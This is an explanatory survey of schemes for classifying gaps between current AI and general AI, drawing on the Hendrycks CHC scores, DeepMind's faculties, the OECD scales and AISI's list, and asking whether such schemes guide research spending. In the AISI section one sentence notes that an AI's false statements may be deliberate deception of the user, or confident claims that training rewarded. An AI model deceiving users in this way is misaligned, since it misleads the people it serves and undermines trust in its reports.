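# Classifying the gaps between current AI and general AI, and whether the categories help to allocate research effort

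## What a capability gap is, and what a list of gaps is for

A capability gap is the distance between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do and a stated reference level, usually the performance of some group of people. Laboratories, research funders, forecasters and safety institutes use lists of such gaps, often sorted into categories such as memory, planning, visual perception or long software projects. The sorting is meant to help the people who allocate scarce data, computing power, money and skilled staff decide which missing ability to work on next. Many lists take artificial general intelligence (AGI) as their end point, meaning AI that matches people across the range of mental work, but the gaps they include depend on how they define AGI, and definitions differ.

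A classification scheme is a set of categories and a rule for assigning gaps to them. Some schemes take their categories from the psychology of human mental abilities, others from the conditions of work or from the kind of scientific advance that closing a gap seems to need. It is an open question whether any of these schemes leads to better decisions than working without categories.

### Capabilities, profiles and jaggedness

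A capability is something a system can do to a given standard, such as solving competition mathematics problems. Researchers mostly measure capabilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. Identifying a gap requires comparing a benchmark score with a reference level, and the same score can be higher than one group of people's but lower than another's. A system's cognitive profile is a list of its scores in each category next to human scores. Jaggedness is unevenness in that profile.

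Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, worked through a small example at Google DeepMind. They took the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and two benchmarks: AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples. For each benchmark they computed

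z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the standard deviation of the human scores. In mathematics the model scored 13.20 against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives z = 1.99. On the puzzles it scored 41% against 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, which gives z = −1.02. If human scores follow a normal distribution, the model stood in roughly the top 3% in one category and the bottom 16% in the other.

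Morris and colleagues also define a jaggedness index, the standard deviation of a model's z-scores across all categories. They first cap each z-score, for instance at ±3, so that one extreme result doesn't dominate the index. The index is zero for a model that beats people by the same margin in every category, or trails them by the same margin in every one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an index of 1.50. Its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 in mathematics and 0.47 on the puzzles, which lowered the index to 0.91. Two benchmarks are far too few to characterize a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only as an illustration. The mathematics score is also measured against experts and the puzzle score against ordinary people, so a common baseline would probably have made Gemini 2.5 Pro's profile look even more jagged.

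The leading models of late 2026 far exceed those scores, but they are still uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports a score of 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that the same model scored a record 170 for mathematics on the index of the research group Epoch AI, but 164 for software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Models also still fail some elementary tasks. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated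 attempts and closely related versions of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The test was built from questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong, so the results reflect known weaknesses more than performance on easy questions in general. Physical tasks are harder still. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at 12% of real household tasks.

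### Why a gap depends on the goal

Suppose the goal is to match the abilities of an educated adult. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. People and AI systems would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and each system's score in each of ten mental faculties would be the percentage of people it outperforms. Under this goal, a poor score in attention is a gap even if no employer would notice it.

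Now suppose the goal is to automate most cognitive work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the natural reference level is then whatever a client or employer accepts. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which reports results on a benchmark of real freelance projects, from architecture to video animation. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work. The best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on their organization's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. A month later,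 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

Even people who share the economic goal disagree about which work belongs on the list. One could choose domains by share of national output, or from O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, reject both methods because they expect the effects of frontier AI to fall very unevenly across the economy. Their benchmark covers chip design, quantitative trading and materials science, among other fields, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate.

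A third possible goal is the ability to learn new skills from little experience. shash42 (2025), in *An Alternative Way to Forecast AGI*, treats this as the meaning of "intelligence" in a generally intelligent agent, alongside breadth of use and the ability to carry out long chains of action. The size of this gap depends heavily on whether one considers only learning during a test or also the training that came before it. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later benchmark in the ARC series that presents unfamiliar rules, which suggests almost no gap. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, while developers train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

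One model, GPT-6 Astra, has a near-perfect score on novel puzzles and about two thirds of the marks at an ordinary research organization. The two percentages come from different scales, so you can't subtract one from the other. But they show why "how far is this model from AGI?" has no answer until someone names a goal.

An early attempt to settle what the goal should be came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, better known as the "Levels of AGI" paper, compared nine definitions and drew six principles from them. A definition of AGI, they argued, should:

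- describe what a system can do and leave open how it does it;
- require both breadth and a level of performance;
- cover mental tasks, including learning and knowing when to ask for help, without requiring physical ones;
- count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it;
- rest on tasks that people value in real life;
- mark stages along the way as well as an end point.

"Levels of AGI" divides AI performance into five stages. "Emerging" is about the level of an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" are set at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and the last stage is "Superhuman". As of September 2023, the paper rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI.

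These principles determine what belongs on a list of gaps. The household robot's 12% is not an obstacle to AGI under this definition, but it is still a gap for anyone who wants to automate all paid work. A system that could do an accountant's job but may not legally sign the accounts has no capability gap either, because the obstacle is the law. The principles define the goal, but allocating a budget also requires knowing which gaps can be fixed and how much that would cost.

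### Who uses the lists, and how a list becomes a budget

Laboratories allocate data, computing power and staff. In the jaggedness paper, Morris and colleagues suggest that developers compute profiles at several points while building a model, to see whether a data set or training method makes the profile more or less even. shash42 wanted a list to guide their own research, to provide a top-down view in a field that mostly improves on what it already has, and to help with forecasting, and suspected that companies keep similar roadmaps internally.

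A gap list can help public funders identify work that companies neglect. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) name six groups of abilities that they think AI training data captures poorly, including emotional intelligence and metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking). To fill these gaps, they call for large new collections of data on human behavior and brain activity, which public funders could support.

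Forecasters mostly allocate attention, by deciding which abilities to watch. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) argues that, for economists, the areas where AI starts to improve quickly may indicate which jobs it will affect. Safety institutes allocate testers and testing time, and they often regard a gap as a protection. A system that writes excellent attack code but cannot plan across several domains still depends on a human partner, so the risk rises when the planning gap closes. A laboratory and a safety institute can therefore agree on a system's strengths and gaps but disagree about which of them are desirable.

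For all of these users, the route from a list to a decision has the same six steps:

1. Choose the categories.
2. Measure a system in each category against a reference level.
3. Combine the scores with an aggregation rule, the formula that turns category scores into one overall score.
4. Estimate what it would cost to close each gap.
5. Spend the money, or assign the data, machines or people.
6. Check whether the gap closed, and whether the spending closed it.

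A mistake in an early step carries through to the later ones, so if the categories omit an ability, no later step can direct money to it. The cost estimate matters as much as the measurement, because a moderate gap that one new data set would close can be a better investment than a huge one that nobody knows how to approach. The final check is harder than it looks. Gemini's rise on the visual puzzles, from well below the human average to somewhat above it, shows that the gap closed from one model to the next, but not why. A larger general training run might have done the same without anyone having listed visual reasoning as a weakness. To credit the list, researchers would need to compare the model with one that received the same resources but no targeting.

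### What makes a scheme useful

To guide spending, a scheme must do more than describe AI accurately. Its categories must cover the gaps, be separable, be measured against a stated baseline, each link to a remedy, and outlast the next few models. Existing schemes and test collections fail on each of these five requirements.

Coverage means that every important gap has a place, including gaps that nobody has identified yet. The laboratories' own test suites had poor coverage in late 2025. Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and had a language model match each to a three-tier list of human abilities. The tiers run from abilities that AI has mastered, such as language comprehension, to rarely explored ones, such as cognitive flexibility, empathy and lifelong learning. Nearly all the benchmarks tested only abilities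 in the first two tiers. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2 and τ²-bench, which tests how well a model cooperates with customers in a support setting. Part of this finding follows from how the list is defined, because its last tier consists of abilities that AI research has neglected.

An untested ability may still be strong. Mineault and colleagues count social reasoning among the missing abilities, but in the profiles measured in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026), social cognition is among the strongest abilities, and action planning and object permanence are near the bottom. Morris and colleagues conceded in 2023 that nobody can list every task a general intelligence could perform, and proposed a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding new tasks. To allow for gaps not yet identified, a classification scheme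 can similarly keep an open category for failures that fit nowhere else.

Separability requires that a failure in one category can be told apart from a failure in another. If a model reads a photographed receipt and gives the wrong total, it may have misread the numbers or added them incorrectly, and the two faults call for different training data. Kelly and colleagues ran into this problem when they sorted elementary errors into five broad areas such as logical reasoning and visual perception. In a pilot set of 500 prompts, these categories often "entangled multiple skills within a single prompt", so the team split them into 23 narrower ones. Finer categories do not fully solve the problem. Burnell and colleagues, whose scheme is among the most careful, say that its faculties interact and overlap.

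The trouble with baselines is clearest in the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The human times come from people who succeeded at the task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with failed human attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time the horizon takes to double, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. The estimates are therefore much more useful to a forecaster who follows the trend than to a funder who wants to know the size of the gap today.

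Other benchmarks have no human baseline, and Hong and colleagues point out that their designers often calibrate them to earlier AI systems. The abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). METR's latest tests include tasks that call for judgment, where human opinion is the standard. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found little or nothing of use among the evaluations that models designed for them, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

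A category can describe a real and roughly measurable weakness without helping researchers decide what to do about it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, concluded after a series of demanding trials that the remaining weaknesses of Claude Fable 5.2 lay less in simple errors than in taste and judgment. The model built an online version of a famously hard literature course that was accurate but, in its first draft, joyless. Mollick could not always tell whether such a result reflected a difference in taste, a poor instruction or a weakness of the model. Classifying the problem as "taste" doesn't help researchers decide what data to collect. "Tasks whose results a computer can check" is a more useful category because reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well on such tasks, and a laboratory can build more of them.

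Mineault and colleagues propose training AI on recordings of people thinking aloud, eye-tracking data and brain recordings to instill metacognition and the other abilities on their list. They suggest about 500 hours of data as a first milestone, and acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether such training would work.

Capability gaps can also close quickly. In 2023 the "Levels of AGI" paper listed mathematics among the areas where the best chatbots were only at the Emerging level, the lowest rating for any AI. Three years later, GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks. A grant program that treated mathematics as a lasting weakness would have lost its rationale before its first doctoral students graduated. Individual tests become outdated even faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, uses nine tests in its current index, and its methodology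 page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, lists 14 others as "legacy". Those 14 include AIME 2025, the mathematics test from the Gemini example, and a version of τ²-bench.

Headings such as coding and science can outlast the current tests grouped under them, so any stability in a scheme must come from its categories. But stable categories can be harder to interpret. Morris and colleagues note in their jaggedness paper that schemes based on human cognition have a manageable ten to twenty top-level categories, but that a user or policymaker may struggle to translate a score in one of them into practical usefulness. Lists of work skills are easier to interpret, but they run to 232 activities in O*NET and around 14,000 skills in its European counterpart, and they shift as AI changes the jobs. Records of what people actually use AI for may be the most valuable to policymakers, but they are available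 only after the systems are in use.

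## Sorting gaps by human mental abilities

Psychologists have measured differences in people's mental abilities for more than a century, and their results provide ready-made categories for describing what AI lacks. Two detailed schemes draw on these results. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) adapted a theory of human intelligence into ten categories, scored two OpenAI models in each, and added the scores into a single percentage. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a framework in March 2026 that also has ten categories, but the two lists only partly match, and the team has not yet published scores for any real system.

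### From test scores to categories

Hendrycks and colleagues start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence that grew out of correlations between test scores. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test will usually do well on another, and somewhat less reliably on a test of rotating shapes in the mind. To find the structure behind such patterns, psychologists give many tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. They then use factor analysis to look for a few hidden dimensions, called factors, that could have produced the correlations. In the basic model, a person's score on test i is

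xᵢ = aᵢ₁f₁ + aᵢ₂f₂ + … + eᵢ

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the person's levels on the factors, each a is a weight for how strongly the test depends on that factor, and eᵢ is whatever is peculiar to the test, including luck. Tests with large weights on the same factor form a group, which psychologists name after what the tests seem to have in common. The factors usually correlate with one another too, so the same procedure works again one level up.

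*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the version of the theory that psychologist Kevin McGrew set out in 2009. This version has a general factor at the top, 16 broad abilities below it, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, such as induction (working out a rule from examples). Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow this structure, at least loosely.

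McGrew also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* with 32 others. The paper reduces the 16 broad abilities to ten. It drops six: smell, touch, the sense of bodily movement, two kinds of motor ability, and specialist knowledge. It then merges two kinds of mental speed into one category and splits long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each category counts for 10% of the total, so the split gives long-term memory twice the weight it would have had as a single ability.

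None of these choices follows from CHC theory itself. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of ways to define AGI, distinguishes the theory, which was developed independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. It does see an advantage in using an existing structure, because a developer can't pass by picking only the abilities at which its model excels. But researchers can start from the same theory and end up with a different list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting AI performance, keeps only five broad domains from CHC, adds a sensorimotor one, and moves memory and speed to a separate part of the evaluation. The human data are good evidence that these abilities vary separately among people, but they don't show which of them an AI needs or whether AI models differ along the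 same lines.

### What the tests require of a machine

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the breadth and quality of a well-educated adult's mental abilities, which they represent as a score of 100%. By "well-educated" they mean someone who has mastered all the tested areas, a higher bar than a college degree.

The scheme is a collection of task descriptions with examples, and anyone can use it to grade a model by hand. Some tasks come straight from psychology. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Hendrycks and colleagues use to test adaptation, the test-taker sorts cards by an unexplained rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. In the dual n-back test, the test-taker watches a stream of images while listening to a stream of sounds, and reports when an image or sound matches the one from a few steps earlier. To test long-term storage, the grader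 asks the model for the name of a person it was introduced to the day before, or the ending of a draft novel it read then. Other tasks would not appear in a psychological test, such as generating a short video or speaking in a voice that doesn't sound robotic.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept existing benchmarks as evidence, but they usually treat a high score on one as necessary but not sufficient. They also advise graders to reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on something very close to the test. The scheme is less likely to become outdated than a fixed benchmark, since graders can always switch to the best tests available. But it is also less precise, because two graders can reach different totals, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Burnell and colleagues object that earlier efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

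Automatic scoring has its own problems. *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents* (2026) describes ten web-based tasks modeled on the Wechsler intelligence tests for children, covering ages 6 to 16 and mapped to CHC theory. An AI agent completes the tasks in a browser, and the platform combines the results into four index scores and then an IQ. It measures processing speed by counting the correct operations an agent completes within a time limit. Children and agents can both take this test, but a slow browser could lower an agent's score even if the agent itself is fast.

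### The scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025. Each category is worth ten points.

| Category | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
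| Working memory | 2 | 4 or 5 | Sound (0 of 2), images and video (1 of 4), combining the senses (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), avoiding hallucinations (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), visual reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds, rhythm and musical judgment (0 of 3), voice (2 of 3) |
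| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27** | **57 or 58** | |

The two totals for GPT-5 differ because the paper gives two scores for working memory. The summary table lists 5 points, which gives 58%, but the detailed scores add up to 4, which gives the 57% in the discussion and on the project's website.

By the detailed scores, GPT-5 was 43 points short of AGI. The largest share, 16 points, was in vision, hearing, and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound. Another ten were in memory storage, seven in speed, six in retrieval, and only four in reasoning and general knowledge together. A funder who heard just the 57% total might wrongly think the model had roughly half an adult's reasoning ability. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile. They also call equal weights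 one of many possible choices.

Hendrycks and colleagues put the most stress on GPT-5's score of zero for memory storage. The model could work with a long document while it was in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, but it kept no lasting record of what it had learned. They compare this to amnesia and think it may be the most important bottleneck on the way to AGI. They call the heavy use of long context windows a "capability contortion", in which one strength covers for a weakness elsewhere. They argue that this workaround takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Similarly, a model that searches the web before answering will make fewer factual errors, but its own recall is no more reliable.

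For this category, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a memory module that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numerical settings that training produces) as new experience comes in. They don't estimate the module's cost or test it, so the profile points to a direction for research without showing that it is the best use of additional funding.

Small decisions about how to group abilities can also change the result. Jolakoski and colleagues wanted to model how AI use might affect human thinking over decades, and needed to reduce the ten categories to two. They put reasoning, working memory and speed into "fluid" intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. They put knowledge, literacy, mathematics and both kinds of long-term memory into "crystallized" intelligence, which comes from learning and experience. Vision and hearing fitted neither group, so they left them out. On their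 combined measure, GPT-5 reached 0.54 of the human baseline. Moving the two long-term memory categories into the fluid group raised this to 0.66, and dropping them raised it to 0.72. Adding vision and hearing to either group changed the result by no more than 0.03. The model's underlying scores were the same throughout, so the treatment of long-term memory alone could raise the result by a third.

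There are no official scores for models newer than GPT-5. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and Jolakoski and colleagues were still using the GPT-5 results in the autumn. Some of those results are probably out of date. GPT-5 got half marks for induction and none for adaptation, whereas GPT-6 Astra has a near-perfect score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. In mathematics, GPT-5 already had full marks, so the category cannot show any later progress. That is reasonable in a measure of human-level ability, but a laboratory deciding what to do next in mathematics needs other evidence.

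### DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues build their categories from a wider range of evidence, including experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients, and computer models of thinking. Eight of their ten faculties are basic building blocks:

- perception, which takes in information from the environment;
- generation, which produces text, speech and actions;
- attention, which concentrates limited resources on what matters;
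- learning, which acquires knowledge and skills;
- memory, which keeps and retrieves them over time;
- reasoning, which draws valid conclusions;
- metacognition, which monitors and controls the system's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning, suppressing habitual responses and switching between tasks.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require several of the basic faculties to work together. A system could in principle do well on each of the basic faculties and still fail to combine them. For example, it might read a colleague's tone correctly but not use that information in a negotiation.

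To measure a system, evaluators would first give it a broad set of tasks, each targeting a particular ability. The tasks should be private so that no developer can train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format and difficulty, and include some that people find easy and AI systems find hard. A sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would then do the same tasks, and comparing the system's results with theirs would give it a percentile in each faculty.

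Burnell and colleagues discuss what different profiles would mean rather than giving a total score. A system below the human median in any faculty is likely to struggle in some real situations, while one above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many of them. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, although Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions. Most people would not be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties varied independently, only one person in 1,024 would be, though the real share would be higher because human abilities tend to rise and fall together.

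Burnell and colleagues illustrate their profiles with hypothetical systems, so for now the framework is more useful for finding missing tests than missing abilities. They report good benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When they announced the framework, they added executive functions to the faculties most in need of tests and opened a public contest to design such tests. Using the categories to find missing tests is less ambitious than using them to rank research projects, but probably safer, because a funder can verify that an ability has no good private test without knowing how much that ability matters.

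Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that research has yet to show how strongly each faculty affects performance on real tasks. They think some aspects of human thinking will probably turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and they expect AI to develop abilities that fit none of their categories. Some AI systems can already perceive the world by laser ranging. Language models take in text directly, without seeing letters on a page, so the framework lists text perception separately from vision.

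The two schemes also differ in what they test. Burnell and colleagues would assess a complete system, including its built-in tools, on how well it keeps track of information, regardless of the mechanism it uses. Hendrycks and colleagues regard external search and long context windows as workarounds that hide a missing ability. An assistant that writes notes to a file and reads them the next morning might have a good memory on the DeepMind approach, while a strict reading of *A Definition of AGI* would still count its lack of lasting learning as a gap. However, Burnell and colleagues don't accept every tool. They point out that looking up a historical date online demonstrates search rather than memory.

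### Where the schemes differ

In 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its own AI Capability Indicators. They compare AI and robots with human skills on nine scales, each with five levels, where level 5 generally means full human ability. The OECD put AI at about level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and a combined scale for knowledge, learning and memory. It gave level 2 for social interaction, manipulation of objects and robotic intelligence, and between 2 and 3 for metacognition and critical thinking. Problem solving didn't fit a single level. Language models could take in problems stated in everyday words, which is a level 3 skill, but the OECD considered the kinds of problem they could reliably handle closer to level 1.

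Much of the evidence is about GPT-4-era systems, and the low rating for problem solving in particular looks obsolete given the mathematics results of late 2026. The structure of the scales is still useful for comparison.

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten categories | No faculty of its own, but measured across all of them | No scale, though time limits matter in manipulation |
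| Creativity | No category; producing many ideas counts as memory retrieval | No faculty; parts of it fall under executive functions, memory and problem solving | Its own scale |
| Social skill | Spread across knowledge, vision and reasoning | A composite faculty | Its own scale, which includes having a body |
| Robotics | Excluded | Motor control is one form of generation | Two scales |
| Metacognition | No category | One of the eight basic faculties | One scale, shared with critical thinking |
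| Memory and learning | Three categories | Two faculties, with working memory under executive functions | One scale, shared with knowledge |
| Form of the result | Percentage of AGI | Percentile for each faculty | Level from 1 to 5 on each scale |

All three schemes cover language, vision, memory and some form of reasoning. They differ most where an ability is hard to isolate or depends partly on things other than the mind. Burnell and colleagues leave out speed as a faculty because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They also leave out creativity, because people disagree about what counts as a good creative result and because novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behavior in general. The OECD includes creativity despite finding no comprehensive benchmark for it.

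These choices affect who could use each scheme to set priorities. *A Definition of AGI* would not help a robotics program, because it deliberately leaves out physical skills. An institute worried about AI's powers of persuasion would find them listed under social cognition in DeepMind's scheme, but would have to combine several categories to cover them in *A Definition of AGI*.

A category can also be so broad that systems with different gaps get the same score. The OECD rated both GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog, AIBO, at level 2 for social interaction. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body and no sense of identity. AIBO had a body and a basic identity but was worse at solving social problems. GPT-4o's developers would need to build a robot, while AIBO's would need to improve their robot's software, but the shared rating doesn't show this difference.

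### A reasoning gap or a perception gap?

In an ARC-style puzzle, three pairs of colored grids follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply that rule to a fourth grid. An AI model might solve most of these puzzles when it receives each grid as rows of numbers, but fail most of them when it receives each grid as a picture.

In the scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues, this failure could count under induction, a part of on-the-spot reasoning worth four points, or under visual reasoning, a part of visual processing worth two. GPT-5 got two points for induction and none for visual reasoning, which would fit poor perception, poor spatial reasoning or both. In DeepMind's framework, the failure could fall under any of three categories. Perception covers locating the colored squares, problem solving covers finding the pattern (fluid reasoning), and executive functions cover rotating a shape in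 the mind (working memory).

The label matters because the teams would spend the money differently. A vision team might collect images with exact descriptions, or redesign the part of the model that converts pictures into numbers. A reasoning team might generate thousands of new puzzles and reward the model for solving them. If the model is misreading the grids, training it on more puzzles could use a lot of computing power and barely improve the score.

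A simple experiment can help to decide. Suppose the model solves 90% of the puzzles as text and 40% of the same puzzles as pictures. The researchers ask it to copy each picture into rows of numbers, and it gets every grid in the puzzle right 50% of the time. If misreading were the only additional problem with pictures, it should solve about

0.50 × 0.90 = 45%

of them. That is close to the 40% they observed, so most of the shortfall lies in perception and the vision team has the stronger claim. Now suppose that it copies 95% of the puzzles correctly. The prediction becomes 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, and better perception alone would do little to close the gap. The model can read the grid and can find the rule, but fails to do both when the puzzle comes as a picture. Neither "reasoning" nor "perception" describes that fault, and the budget should probably go to joint training on both.

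The calculation assumes that reading errors are equally common in easy and hard puzzles, and that the model never solves a puzzle it has misread. The text version isn't a pure test of reasoning, because it gives the model the exact position and color of every square. Some rules, such as those that involve counting, are easier to find in text, while a person would recognize a broken circle much faster in the picture. Even so, comparing two versions of one task gives more guidance than a low score in either category.

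Researchers can also look at how a model fails. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff at ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC benchmarks, downloaded the logs and reasoning from every public game the models had played and wrote a correct strategy for each game. They then had AI coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy to find where it went wrong, and looked for failures that recurred across games. Researchers can use such records to distinguish a model that misjudges what is on the screen from one that sees it correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, as long as the written reasoning reflects what the model did.

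A model's low score can be caused by the test setup. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. In ARC Prize's standard setup, which works the same way for every company's models, it scored 62.7%, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Someone who saw only the lower score could have attributed the missing 37 points to weak reasoning, planning or memory and asked for a training budget, but changing the software that connects the model to the games recovered nearly all of them.

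## Sorting gaps by the conditions of work, and adding them up into forecasts

AI can fail at a task under some conditions and succeed under others, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show. Some researchers therefore sort gaps by the conditions under which AI fails, without saying which mental ability is lacking. For example, a model might write an excellent report in an hour from clear instructions, but a poor one when the work takes three weeks, the client is vague and nobody checks the drafts. A scheme based on working conditions separates these two cases, which would both come under writing or reasoning in a scheme of mental abilities. That makes it easier to use for employers and governments that want to know what work AI could soon take over.

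### The AI Security Institute's list

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, published such a scheme in October 2025. In the full report, *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues asked what AI still lacked before it could automate most cognitive labor, which is what AISI means by AGI. They reviewed the literature, interviewed experts inside and outside the institute, and held a workshop with its research staff. They identified eight indicators of progress, and for each they made a first assessment of the evidence and suggested what else to look for. The shorter public version, AISI's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025), describes six areas.

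| Area | Weakness in 2025 | Possible evidence of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to check | Progress lags behind mathematics and coding | Wins in contests with human judges, such as essay prizes |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People still ahead beyond a few hours | METR's time horizon, and whether the trend holds outside software |
| Complex environments | Surprising failures in field tests | Better results in such tests |
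| Reliability | Confident errors, which add up over many steps | Benchmarks for false statements and long chains of reasoning |
| Adaptability | Little learning on the job | Models that update their own weights in real use |
| Original insight | Recycled ideas and uninteresting hypotheses | More AI hypotheses that hold up, and AI papers in top journals |

The first area affects how developers train and test models, because reinforcement learning depends on checkable results. A strategic decision gives no such signal if its consequences take years to appear and nobody can trace them to a single choice. For complex environments, AISI relied on field tests. In one, Anthropic had put a Claude model in charge of a vending machine, and the business failed to turn a profit. In another, the AI Village project gave teams of agents open-ended challenges such as raising money for charity.

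These areas overlap. AISI points out that small errors can compound over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. A laboratory could therefore lengthen the tasks its model completes by reducing errors at each step, without improving the model's ability to manage a long project. AISI also warns that a false statement may not reflect a capability gap. The model may have learned to sound confident because its training rewarded confident claims, or it may be deceiving the user on purpose, and more factual training data would not fix either problem.

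AISI wanted to study barriers in the relatively near future, so it mainly interviewed experts who think that scaling (training and running language models with ever more computing power) will be enough to produce AGI. It warns readers that the report does not cover the full range of expert opinion. The choice of experts probably shaped the list, because people who expect scaling to suffice tend to describe a weakness as poor performance on some kind of task, which can improve by degrees, while skeptics are more likely to name a missing mechanism. Even so, some of the interviewees thought AGI would be impossible without continual learning, the ability to learn lastingly from experience after deployment. This view is stronger evidence coming from people who are optimistic about scaling than it would be from skeptics.

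The wording of the question also affects the answers. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewers asked AI researchers which milestones would considerably change their views. Coding ability came up most often, eight times, and several participants cited METR's time horizons. One said that an AI that wrote 10,000 lines of entirely correct code could rewrite most of PyTorch, a standard software library for machine learning. These milestones are far easier to measure than original insight. Asking experts what would change their minds therefore produces a less complete list than asking what is missing, but one that can be checked.

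### How the list held up in 2026

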